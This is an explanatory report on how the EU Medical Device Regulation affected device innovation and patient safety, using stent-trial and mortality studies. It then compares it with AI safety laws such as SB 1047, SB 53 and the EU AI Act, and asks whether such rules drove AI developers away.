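The model is about the patent protection that companies lose while they wait for certification. It predicts that three extra years of protection for class III devices would increase development work aimed at the EU by about 13.5 per cent if the EU were the only market. With the United States included, total development work would rise by 5.6 per cent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, and nobody has checked them against actual research spending. They also describe the benefit of a possible remedy, not the damage the MDR has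 done.

Economists have applied difference-in-differences to another EU-wide law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which covers privacy. Blind, Niebel and Rammer (2022) used a survey of innovation in German firms and found that the law led to additional innovation but shifted the focus away from radical innovation. Researchers could use the same survey to study the MDR if it includes enough device makers.

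A recent relaxation of the MDR may make the regulation's effect easier to isolate. Since July 2026, manufacturers of 67 types of implants and class III devices, up from 12 in the original law, have been able to rely on existing data instead of running a new clinical investigation, according to MedTech Europe's *New EU rules make it easier to keep trusted medical devices on the market*. A researcher could compare the 55 added types with similar devices not on the list, much as Rogers did in the United States. But the EU chose technologies with a long record of safe use, such as feeding tubes and orthodontic devices, so the results would show more about improvements to old products than about new kinds of implant.

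Data on delays will also improve. From January 2028, every notified body must publish its median time from application to certificate, so researchers will no longer have to rely on surveys to find out how long certification takes. Binding time limits for each stage of certification will apply from February 2027, but they will cover all device types at once, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison.

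## What did patients gain and lose?

Nobody has measured whether the MDR has helped or harmed patients on balance. The best study of the trade-off concerns heart stents sold before the reform, and it suggests that Europe required too little evidence at the time. In a model of deaths in Germany, the MDR is more likely to reduce deaths than to increase them, but the model's author had to assume how much safer devices would become.

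### When a later launch is not a loss

When a device arrives late or never, patients lose only if it would have worked better than the treatment they received instead. Lawmakers wrote the MDR partly to keep some products out. Each month that the Lyon company's hernia mesh spends in trial deprives patients of a better treatment if the mesh improves on existing ones, but protects them if it wears through into nearby tissue. Nobody knows which is true before the trial, and the number of delayed launches or withdrawn products doesn't show whether patients were worse off.

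European hospitals could buy CoStar, a stent (a small mesh tube that holds open a narrowed heart artery), while its maker was still running the large trial that the FDA required. Early results from small samples looked promising, but the full trial found that CoStar was less effective than existing stents, and its share of the European market fell sharply.

### What European doctors learned from American trials

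Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, estimated the value of such trials. They used monthly records of stent purchases from 2004 to 2013 at 416 hospitals in five European countries and 372 in the United States. Stents were high-risk devices in both places, but only the FDA generally required a large trial of effectiveness.

| | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
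| Stents on the market, on average | 39 | 11 |
| Stents in use at a typical hospital | 8 | 5 |
| Stents with a published trial before launch | 20% | 86% |
| Patients in those trials (median) | 280 | 1,313 |
| Length of those trials (median) | 19 months | 28 months |

About four fifths of the stent models sold in Europe never reached the United States, and these accounted for 23 per cent of European use. The rest reached American patients on average ten months later than European ones, or 17 months later for the newer, drug-releasing type.

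Grennan and Town compared stents sold in Europe whose makers were running American trials at the time with stents sold there whose makers were not. Comparing Europe with the United States directly would have mixed the effect of testing with differences in prices and medical habits. The same European hospitals could buy both kinds of stent, but new trial data was arriving only for the first. If doctors valued the data, their opinions of the stents being tested should have settled as results came in, and they should have used those stents more as the risk fell.

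The purchases broadly fit this prediction. At launch, use of the stents in American trials varied about as much as use of the others. After two years, the variation had fallen by more than half for the stents in trials but by only about a sixth for the others. Average use of the stents in trials had also risen more. The gap between the groups on these simple measures could be due to chance, but a fuller statistical model showed significant learning from trials and none from ordinary use.

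Manufacturers tended to put their better stents through American trials, which could have misled the researchers. But doctors were initially about as uncertain about those stents as about the others, and the pattern remained when the researchers compared stents with similar initial use. The researchers also found no sign of learning about balloon catheters, for which European and American requirements were similar.

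### How much testing would have been best

A longer trial tells doctors more about a stent but makes patients wait for it. To weigh the two, Grennan and Town modelled a doctor who prefers stents with higher expected quality and dislikes uncertainty about that quality. In simplified form:

value of a stent = expected quality − (*ρ* / 2) × *σ*² − effect of its price

Here *ρ* is how strongly the doctor dislikes risk, and *σ* is the uncertainty about the stent's quality. Testing reduces *σ*. With the study's estimates, the uncertainty after *T* extra months of American-style trials is:

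*σ*² = 1 / (10.4 + 18.8 + 1.6 × *T*)

The first number reflects what doctors know about new stents in general, and the second reflects what they learn from the European tests. Those tests therefore gave doctors as much information as nearly 12 months of American trials (18.8 ÷ 1.6). The next table shows what happens in the model as testing increases while the choice of stents and their prices stay the same.

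| Testing before launch | Uncertainty (*σ*) | Examined patients who receive a stent | Expected loss per stent from misjudging quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 12.5% | $1,096 |
| European tests | 0.19 | 24.0% | $560 |
| European tests plus 6 months | 0.16 | 26.4% | $429 |
| European tests plus 12 months | 0.14 | 27.9% | $348 |
| European tests plus 18 months | 0.13 | 29.0% | $292 |
| European tests plus 30 months | 0.11 | 30.3% | $221 |

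The first six extra months of trials reduce the expected loss by $131 per stent, while the 12 months from month 18 to month 30 reduce it by only $71. The harm from waiting doesn't shrink in the same way, so at some point another month of trials harms patients more than the added information helps them.

To find that point, the researchers added the benefit to patients and the profits of manufacturers, then subtracted the cost of trials. Their first calculation assumed that longer trials only delayed stents. Their second assumed that trials also cost $1.6 million a month, a figure from the 2010 survey by Makower and colleagues, and so kept some stents off the market. The ranges below cover both calculations.

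| Assumption | Best length of extra trials | Gain over the European rules of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 16–17 months | 3.9–6.3% |
| Europe also learns from American trials | 6–13 months | 1.0–2.7% |
| Trials cost twice as much | 7–17 months | 2.4–6.3% |
| New stents vary half as much in quality | 0–1 month | 0–0.1% |
| Trials are a fifth as informative | 0–1 month | 0–0.1% |
| Doctors learn as much after launch as from trials, at no cost | None | 15–18% |

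Grennan and Town conclude that American requirements for stents were close to the best possible and that European ones were too lax. Europe could get by with lax requirements partly because it learned from American trials for free. If the United States had reduced its testing to the European level, the benefit from stents in Europe would have fallen by an estimated 6.4 per cent.

The result supports the MDR's requirement for more clinical evidence, at least for devices like stents, but it doesn't justify every delay. In the model, patients gain from a longer wait because a larger trial is producing data, so they gain nothing from the months a finished file spends in a notified body's queue.

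The table also shows why the result may not apply to other devices. A new version of a familiar catheter may differ so little from the last one that doctors would learn almost nothing from a long trial. The study also leaves out how testing requirements affect the earlier stages of invention. Rogers found that companies developed more devices after the FDA relaxed its rules, so including this effect could shorten the best trial length. Every stent in the data had some safety testing, so the study can't show what basic safety checks are worth.

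### A model of deaths in Germany

In *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality*, Gandjour (2026) tried to compare the deaths that the MDR prevents in Germany with those it causes. He started with the number of people that devices kill each year. German authorities recorded 184 deaths from 2005 to 2015, or about 17 a year, but many deaths go unreported. Scaling British figures to Germany's population gives an estimate of about 420 a year, and scaling American ones gives 2,500 to 3,000. Gandjour settled on a range of 300 to 2,500 a year.

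Gandjour then assumed that the MDR would prevent 75 per cent of these deaths, which gives 225 to 1,875 lives saved a year. He chose 75 per cent as the middle of a range from 50 to 100 per cent, and no data from the MDR's first years support it. Even the low end of that range, half of all deaths from devices, seems optimistic. His upper figure for German deaths comes from American reports, and the United States already required more evidence for high-risk devices. If so many deaths occurred under the stricter system, stricter testing is unlikely to prevent most of them.

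On the other side, Gandjour estimated that modern devices and surgery prevent 13,000 to 25,000 deaths a year in Germany, with a central figure of 19,000. He based this on gains in life expectancy and checked it against estimates for 14 types of device, which added up to about 16,500. In the central case he assumed that 15 per cent of devices disappear because of the MDR. He separated niche devices, for small groups such as children or people with rare diseases, from the rest:

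| Central case | Niche devices | Other devices |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the lives saved by devices | 10% | 90% |
| Share of withdrawn products | 40% | 60% |
| Share of the loss that substitutes do not make up | 64% | 30% |
| The three multiplied together | 2.6% | 16.2% |

The last row adds up to 18.8 per cent, and 19,000 × 15% × 18.8% is about 535 extra deaths a year. The most favourable assumptions give 163. The least favourable give 1,884 in the article's summary and 1,589 in its main text, but applying the article's formula gives about 1,812.

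The formula probably understates the losses. Suppose niche devices account for half of all products, half of the lives saved and half of the withdrawals, and nothing can replace a withdrawn product. If a tenth of products disappear, patients should lose about a tenth of the benefit, but the formula gives a twentieth. Another simplification overstates the losses. Manufacturers tend to drop products that sell poorly, so if 15 per cent of products are withdrawn, they probably account for far fewer than 15 per cent of the lives saved.

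Gandjour estimates that delays in certification add a one-off 1,330 deaths, with a range of 700 to 4,200 in the paper's summary but 700 to 2,400 in its main text. He treated about 16 per cent of devices as unavailable for 13 to 18 months, because that share of the old certificates due to expire by May 2024 had already lapsed by January 2023. He gave these devices less weight because manufacturers tend to certify their most important products first. The estimate is probably still too high, because the EU extended the deadlines in March 2023 and a lapsed certificate does not prove that hospitals ran out of a product.

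The next table, calculated from these figures, shows how the result changes with the assumed fall in deaths from devices. Each cell gives the net number of lives saved per year, after subtracting the 535 deaths caused by withdrawals.

| Deaths from devices per year before the MDR | 25% fall | 50% fall | 75% fall | 100% fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | −460 | −385 | −310 | −235 |
| 1,400 (middle of the range) | −185 | +165 | +515 | +865 |
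| 2,500 | +90 | +715 | +1,340 | +1,965 |

If devices killed only 300 people a year, the MDR would cause more deaths than it prevented, even if it made every device perfectly safe. In the middle row, it would prevent as many deaths as it caused if it stopped about 38 per cent of device deaths. At the assumed 75 per cent, it would take two and a half years to offset the 1,330 deaths from delays.

Gandjour also ran 1,000 simulations with values drawn from his ranges, and in 28 per cent of them the MDR caused more deaths than it prevented. That figure leaves out deaths from delays, and its reliability depends on the ranges, which exclude both a 25 per cent fall and no fall at all.

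The model counts only deaths, so it misses most of the kind of harm that PIP implants and surgical mesh caused. It also leaves out devices that the MDR stopped companies from developing. That loss could be the largest of all or very small.

### What has happened since the MDR applied

Reports of device incidents rose by more than 20 per cent between 2022 and 2024. Devices may have harmed more people, but the MDR may equally have made manufacturers and hospitals better at reporting harm. Gandjour cites an estimate that Australians officially report only about 0.5 per cent of adverse events with devices. If reporting in Europe were as rare, a rise from five reports per thousand events to six would increase the number of reports by 20 per cent without any change in safety.

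Reporting rules also affect the count. MedTech Europe's (2025) report on paperwork under the new laws lists complaints about having to report "low value events" and to file a separate report for each device. Manufacturers have an interest in reporting less, but if they are right, some of the reports concern minor problems. To tell whether devices became safer, researchers would need to know how many patients used each type and how many of them were seriously harmed, before and after the reform. The European Commission says no consolidated safety statistics existed under the directives.

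The Commission also notes that no major safety crisis has occurred since the new laws were introduced, but this is weak evidence that they made devices safer. The three scandals that discredited the directives came to light over about 25 years, or roughly one every eight years. At that rate, there would be a better than even chance of no scandal between May 2021 and the Commission's evaluation in December 2025, even if the MDR had changed nothing. Faults can also go unnoticed for years, as the PIP fraud did, and a scandal involving a legacy device would not necessarily show that the MDR's standards had failed.

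### Why doctors want to keep the evidence standards

Hwang and colleagues found that devices launched first in Europe had more safety alerts and recalls, which is one reason to want stronger evidence before launch. Doctors also complain about how little evidence they can see. The BioMed Alliance, the federation of medical societies, cites a research project it took part in, which reviewed published studies. For 71 high-risk heart devices, the project found no randomised trial published before the CE mark. For 30 orthopaedic implants, it found no published clinical study of any kind before the CE mark, and a quarter of them still had none up to 20 years later. The orthopaedic figures largely describe the old system, so they explain why doctors wanted reform but don't show whether it worked.

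The federation wants more randomised trials of high-risk devices and objects to some of the evidence the EU still accepts. Guidance under the MDR lets manufacturers of older devices supplement earlier data with a survey of health professionals, but the federation considers such surveys of extremely limited value. The federation would give longer certificates to established low-risk products, but not to joint replacements or heart valves, whose problems may appear late. That risk is a reason for caution about the current proposal to end fixed five-year renewals.

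Patients and doctors told the Commission that the directives had given them too little information about devices and their clinical data. More than 65 per cent of respondents to a public consultation now say that patients have access to information about devices and their use, although the respondents were not a representative sample. Access to the underlying studies is still poor. Manufacturers surveyed for the Commission had published fewer than half of their clinical investigation reports and summaries. The BioMed Alliance (2025) later called for full publication of clinical studies, which would help doctors without requiring new trials.

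### Why delay can also harm patients

In its proposal to loosen the laws, the European Commission argues that poorer availability and slower innovation harm healthcare and patient safety. According to the BioMed Alliance, supplies of one balloon catheter used on newborn babies became precarious, with potentially life-threatening consequences. Doctors may need such a catheter within days or hours to open a passage between the heart's upper chambers in babies born with the two main arteries leaving the heart the wrong way round. A group of Belgian hospitals asked 15 notified bodies to review a device for heart specialists, and all of them declined.

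In a position paper on incident reporting, the trade group MedTech Europe (2025) makes a related argument about staff time. It objects to notified bodies repeating the authorities' evaluation of individual reports, because manufacturers could spend that time keeping products available. A second reviewer might catch something the first missed, but nobody seems to have measured how often that happens.

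Doctors can want both stronger evidence and faster access without contradiction, because devices differ so much. The BioMed Alliance points out that a coronary stent and the tube through which a doctor inserts instruments into a blood vessel are both in class III, but that only the stent needs a trial of effectiveness. It would accept less evidence before sale for children's devices, rare conditions and breakthrough products if manufacturers had to run further studies afterwards.

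That compromise depends on whether the later studies take place and doctors see the results. Grennan and Town's largest estimated gain, 15 to 18 per cent, came from this kind of learning after launch, but they found almost no such learning in the European stent market. Nobody there systematically linked patients' outcomes to the stents they had received. The MDR requires manufacturers to collect more of this information, but in late 2025 the Commission had not yet made the incident-reporting part of Eudamed available.

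## Have AI rules moved AI development so far?

No leading AI developer is known to have moved its headquarters or research out of California or the European Union because of an AI safety law. This is weak evidence that such laws don't drive developers away, because California's governor vetoed the strictest bill and the laws now in force are light or new. More often, companies have delayed releasing AI products in Europe, usually blaming competition or privacy law. The best measurements of how digital rules affect innovation come from studies of privacy law, and they give more reason for concern.

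### The fight over SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature debated Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that covered AI models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for serious risks, write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely and let an outside auditor check their compliance every year, according to *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024).

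Opponents predicted that companies and people would leave California. In an August letter to Wiener, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to seek "greater opportunity elsewhere" (OpenAI, 2024). Two weeks earlier, Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from California, had written to Wiener that she saw a real risk that companies would incorporate in other places or "simply not release models in California" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz expected a chilling effect on AI investment, according to Fortune (2024).

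These warnings are more persuasive together than separately. A software company can move more easily than a factory because it can hire engineers and rent computers in many places. A safety law adds costs and legal risk before the company knows whether its model will earn anything. If the company responds by withholding the model from the state, local start-ups can't build on it, and engineers and investors may leave for places where the newest technology is available. AI also changes so quickly that a region could fall behind within a year or two. And if the danger is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a law doesn't make anyone safer if it only moves the model's development to another country.

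Wiener called the prediction that companies would leave California a "tired argument", because the bill would apply to any company that offered its services to Californians, wherever it was based. His point answers that prediction, but not Lofgren's other one, that companies might withhold their models. That decision would depend on how the cost of compliance compares with the value of the Californian market, and neither side published an estimate of this comparison.

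The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that the bill would harm smaller developers, while Wiener replied that it covered only the biggest. Both could be right, because small companies often build on models that large ones release for anyone to use. In her letter, Lofgren said she expected large companies to stop releasing these models if they became liable for other people's misuse. Start-ups would then lose access to the technology even if no company moved.

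The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. The AI company Anthropic had criticised an earlier version, but told the governor that the benefits of the amended one probably outweighed the harms. The amendments removed some of the reasons critics had given for expecting developers to leave. For example, the trade group Chamber of Progress had argued in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that the threat of perjury charges would force developers to flee, and Wiener replaced that criminal penalty with a civil one.

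Kwon's letter is also weaker evidence against AI safety rules in general than its most quoted lines suggest. He supported federal regulation and thought a clear national framework would help the United States compete with China. A federal law would remove companies' incentive to move to another state. It might still give them a reason to leave the country, but Kwon did not predict that.

Both chambers passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption* (2026) reports that Newsom wrote that the bill's approach could give the public "a false sense of security". Because of the veto, nobody can check whether companies would have left.

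### The state laws that did pass

California adopted a lighter law, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. The table combines details from KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*.

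| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | In force from January 2027, with the main duties from January 2028 |
| Safety plan or framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes |
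| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No |

Moses points out that California still sets no standard a model must meet before release. The cost of complying with SB 53 therefore comes mostly from writing and publishing documents, much of which large developers had already promised to do. Even if these developers have stayed in California under SB 53, they might have left under SB 1047.

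The companies' other main fear was a patchwork of conflicting state laws. New York's original bill differed markedly from California's, but the state amended it in March 2026 to align the two, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded that the large number of differing laws companies had feared had not materialized for frontier models. OpenAI has since endorsed the three states' shared approach as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The endorsement does not necessarily mean that OpenAI changed its mind about SB 1047, since two of the three laws omit the requirements that would have cost it most.

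California's rules may become stricter. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on compulsory independent checks, auditors placed inside companies and shutdown mechanisms. But President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, and a Justice Department task force is targeting California's laws. Six months after Trump's warning, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026). A company that disliked SB 53 would have good reason to see what happens to California's rules before moving hundreds of researchers.

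### Warnings about the EU AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The act bans some uses of AI and regulates others according to risk. It also sets requirements for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. Like the MDR, it applies to products sold in the EU wherever the developer is based.

European companies made the same prediction about the EU's AI Act as American ones did about SB 1047. In June 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, more than 150 executives from companies including Siemens, Renault and Airbus signed an open letter. They warned that the Act could lead innovative companies to move their activities abroad and investors to withdraw their money from European AI. A month earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply. Two days later he wrote that it had no plans to leave.

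In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission to pause the Act's main obligations for two years. They complained that the rules were unclear and overlapped. The Commission refused at first, but in November it proposed postponing some of the obligations.

In late 2022 the German organisation appliedAI and several partners questioned 113 European AI start-ups for the *AI Act Impact Survey*, the best-known survey of AI start-ups. Half expected the Act to slow AI innovation in Europe, and 16 per cent, about 18 companies, were considering either stopping their AI work or moving outside the EU. The published figure combines the two, so the number considering a move could be anywhere from none to 18. Response bias could have raised the 16 per cent figure, and the companies were responding to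 a draft of the Act that lawmakers later changed. Nobody appears to have checked what the 18 companies did.

### Where the developers are now

OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google and Meta have theirs just to the south. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His office used the same figure when he signed SB 53 a year later. The office may have repeated an old number, so the match is weak evidence that companies stayed, but no list of departures contradicts it.

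The closest case to an exception is Elon Musk's announcement in July 2024 that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X from California to Texas. He cited a state law on whether schools may tell parents about a pupil's gender identity. The following month he supported SB 1047, although he owned the AI developer xAI. A count of technology companies leaving California that summer would have included his, and readers could have wrongly attributed their move to AI regulation.

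The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California because of opposition to the company's plan to restructure as a for-profit. OpenAI denied planning to leave. The next month California's attorney general, who had the power to challenge the restructuring, announced that OpenAI had committed to stay in the state. The dispute was about charity law, not AI safety. The commitment also makes OpenAI's continued presence a poorer test of whether SB 53 drives companies out, since OpenAI may have been less free to leave.

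The largest American AI developers have expanded in Europe. OpenAI has opened offices in Dublin, Paris, Brussels and Munich since 2023, and Anthropic, which already had an office in Dublin, announced new ones in Paris and Munich in November 2025. Much of the work in these offices is sales, customer support and policy, which a company needs near its customers whatever it thinks of the law. Both companies also hired researchers in London and Zurich, which are outside the EU. Both cities have had strong AI laboratories for years, and Google's were an obvious place to recruit from. The hiring may therefore not have been an attempt to avoid the AI Act, and it would not have exempted the companies' models anyway.

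Few of the leading developers were in the EU, so few could have left. Mistral, the most prominent, started in Paris in 2023 while the AI Act was being negotiated, and it is still there. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, signed the 2023 letter warning of an exodus, yet chose Paris as the headquarters of the company he started after leaving Meta. These two companies are too few to establish a trend. The figures on start-ups moving to the United States, mostly for money and customers, include AI companies, but the studies do not isolate the Act's effect. Nobody has counted the companies most likely to have avoided Europe, which are those whose founders went straight to San Francisco.

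Most large developers chose to comply when the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Commission's voluntary code of practice, which sets out one way to meet the requirements. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty, but kept selling its products in the EU.

### AI products that Europeans waited for

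Lofgren supported the prediction in her letter with one example, Meta's recent decision not to release advanced AI models in Europe because of "their precautionary rules". The models were versions of Llama that could interpret images as well as text. Lofgren did not name the rules, but Meta had told the news site Axios that its difficulty was with the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), not the AI Act. Her example therefore shows that a company will withhold an AI product from a large market when it objects to the rules, but those rules were not about AI safety.

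Most of the other well-known cases also involve different laws. Apple, for example, blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest technology companies to let rivals' products work with their own.

| Product | Company and date of delay | Law the company blamed | Did it come later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard chatbot | Google, May 2023 | None publicly, but Ireland's privacy regulator had asked for more information | Yes, July 2023 |
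| Apple Intelligence | Apple, June 2024 | Competition | Yes, on iPhones around the start of April 2025 |
| Meta AI assistant | Meta, June 2024 | Privacy | Yes, March 2025, with fewer features |
| Llama models that interpret images | Meta, July 2024 | Privacy | No, the licences of September 2024 and April 2025 still excluded developers based in the EU |
| Sora video generator | OpenAI, December 2024 | None named | Yes, February 2025 |
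| Live translation through AirPods | Apple, September 2025 | Competition | Yes, December 2025 |

Five of the six products arrived in Europe, all within about ten months of the announced delay. The sixth case was only a partial withdrawal, because Meta's licences allowed Europeans to use products that other companies had built with its models. European developers could not build on the models directly, which is close to the harm that Lofgren predicted for California.

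These six prominent examples are not a full count, and a list of announced delays omits products that companies never planned to release in Europe. The stated reasons also need some caution. When Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, it was fighting the Commission over that law, so it had an interest in making European customers feel the law's downsides. It was also introducing Apple Intelligence gradually elsewhere, language by language, and might not have launched it everywhere in Europe at once even without the law.

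The AI Act does not appear in the third column, but this proves little about its future effect. Nearly all of these delays began before August 2025, and until then the Act placed few requirements on such products. Lofgren had feared that some leading developers would withhold models from California under SB 1047. None is known to have done so since SB 53 took effect, but SB 53 costs far less to obey than SB 1047 would have.

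### What the EU's privacy law did to apps and investment

The GDPR has applied since May 2018, long enough for economists to measure some of its effects. It regulates how companies handle personal data and, like the AI Act, also covers foreign companies that serve people in the EU.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half in the following quarters. Many of the apps that disappeared were probably trivial. But developers can't tell in advance which app will become popular, so halving the number of attempts also loses some successes. The researchers used a model of this process to estimate that GDPR would reduce both the use of apps and their value to consumers by about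 a third in the long run.

The study's main weakness is its heavy reliance on comparing the store before and after the law. Google was also removing poor-quality apps in those years, and a maturing market attracts fewer newcomers anyway. The fall was sharp and its timing fits the law, so the law probably caused a large part of it, but the exact share is uncertain. The study also counts apps, so it doesn't show how many developers moved.

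Investment data bear more directly on where innovation happens. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) used difference-in-differences to compare technology start-ups in the EU with those in the United States before and after May 2018. Relative to the American start-ups, the number of weekly deals for EU start-ups fell by 17.6 per cent, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6 per cent.

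The comparison can exaggerate the total loss. If a fund invests $1 million in Austin instead of Berlin, Europe loses $1 million, but the gap between Europe and the United States grows by $2 million. But American start-ups with European customers also had to obey the GDPR, which would make the comparison understate the law's effect. The study covered only the first months after the law applied, when investors knew least about how regulators would enforce it, so part of the fall in investment may have been temporary.

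Later research found longer-lasting effects. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used records from a large cloud computing provider to compare firms in the EU with similar ones in the United States. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 26 per cent less data and used 15 per cent less computing power than they otherwise would have. AI developers need large amounts of both, so privacy law could plausibly slow AI work in Europe this way. But the study covered ordinary firms in many industries, and storing less personal data was one of the law's aims.

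The survey of German firms by Blind and colleagues shows a milder effect, with more innovation overall but less radical innovation. Garrett Johnson (2022), who reviewed this research in *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation*, found mostly negative effects on companies but warned that researchers struggle to find a comparison group the GDPR did not affect. The studies are good enough to show that a market-access rule can harm local innovation. They don't show that developers relocated, and none measures what an AI safety law would do.

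### Where the AI Act stands

The first amendments to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), six days before the requirements for many high-risk systems were due to apply. High-risk systems include software that sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan, and AI used as a safety component in a regulated product. The table shows the most important dates.

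| Requirement | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on eight practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 | In force |
| Rules for general-purpose models | August 2025 | In force |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale by August 2026 | August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or of children | Not in the original law | December 2026 |
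| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The companies that asked for a two-year pause in 2025 got a delay of 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for regulated products. The delay did not cover the rules for general-purpose models, which are the rules that matter most to the leading developers. The Commission has been able to enforce those rules only since August 2026, so any effect on where companies work or launch has barely had time to appear.

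Parliament adopted the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* attributes the delay to the need to have technical standards and support ready first. The amendments also reduce the number of products that count as high-risk. An AI feature that only assists users or improves performance no longer falls under the strict rules automatically, as long as its failure would not endanger anyone. But lawmakers also tightened the Act by adding the ban on sexual images to the eight existing bans, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

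### One device, two laws

Medical devices that use AI are the only products subject to both the MDR and the AI Act. A program that looks for fractures in X-rays generally needs a notified body's certificate under the MDR, which automatically makes it a high-risk system under the AI Act. From August 2028, its maker will also have to meet the AI Act's requirements, including those on training data, record-keeping and human oversight. Only devices that manufacturers may certify themselves, such as certain class I products, can avoid this high-risk classification, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

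Manufacturers wanted AI in medical devices to be regulated through device law alone, and Parliament agreed with them in March 2026. IPN reports in *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* that Parliament voted to move the device laws from Section A to Section B of Annex I, the AI Act's list of product laws. Most of the Act's requirements don't apply directly to products in Section B, so the EU has to write them into the laws for those products instead. Health Action International objected in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that AI devices would keep the label "high-risk" but lose the meaningful obligations that go with it.

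National governments opposed the change and prevailed, according to the industry group MedTech Europe. Machinery makers got a single set of rules. For devices, the compromise instead lets the Commission switch off particular requirements of the AI Act where device law already contains similar ones, as CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* explains. Until it does, manufacturers have to plan for both laws.

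The dispute has now moved to the reform of the MDR. The European Commission's December 2025 proposal would also amend the AI Act's list of product laws. Taylor Wessing's lawyers expect this to make device law the main framework, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent and notified bodies checking the AI as part of their ordinary assessment. Governments rejected this change in a separate negotiation, but it could return through the MDR reform.

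TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (September 2026) that the MDR reform could take devices out of the AI Act with little notice. On 3 December, the day Parliament's health committee voted, it repeated its objection to exemptions from the Act, which suggests that the committee had not removed them. The company with the fracture software has until August 2028 to comply with the Act's high-risk requirements, and it does not yet know how many of them will still apply to it.

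## What can the device case teach about AI safety rules?

The device record suggests that developers would respond to most AI safety rules by complying or by launching later in the regulated market, and would seldom move away. It is much less reassuring about a limit on training, which a developer could avoid by training elsewhere. Some differences between AI and devices also make relocation more likely, while others make it less likely.

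### Where AI resembles devices and where it differs

Most current AI safety laws, like most of the MDR, are market-access rules. New York's law covers frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). A developer that left Manhattan but kept serving New Yorkers would still have to obey it. Relocation is therefore about as unattractive as it was for device makers, and developers can be expected to launch later instead.

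AI developers have already responded to European rules in this way. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the research organisation GovAI, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic up to May 2026. It found that the companies had delayed or withheld 11 per cent of them in the EU and 7 per cent in Britain, relative to the United States. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, usually data protection law, and found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. It relied on public sources, so some of these attributions probably rest on the companies' own explanations. None of the models publicly released in the first five months of 2026 reached Europe late.

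AI laws are less likely to drive developers away than the device case suggests, because they distribute costs differently. Under the MDR, manufacturers had to pay to certify each product or group of products, so they dropped those that sold poorly. California and New York put their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an American think tank's comparison of nine sets of AI rules, cites estimates from May 2026 that only three models exceed that number of calculations, all from OpenAI or xAI. Developers also replace their models quickly, so they have no equivalent of the decades-old catheters and bone screws that manufacturers had to recertify.

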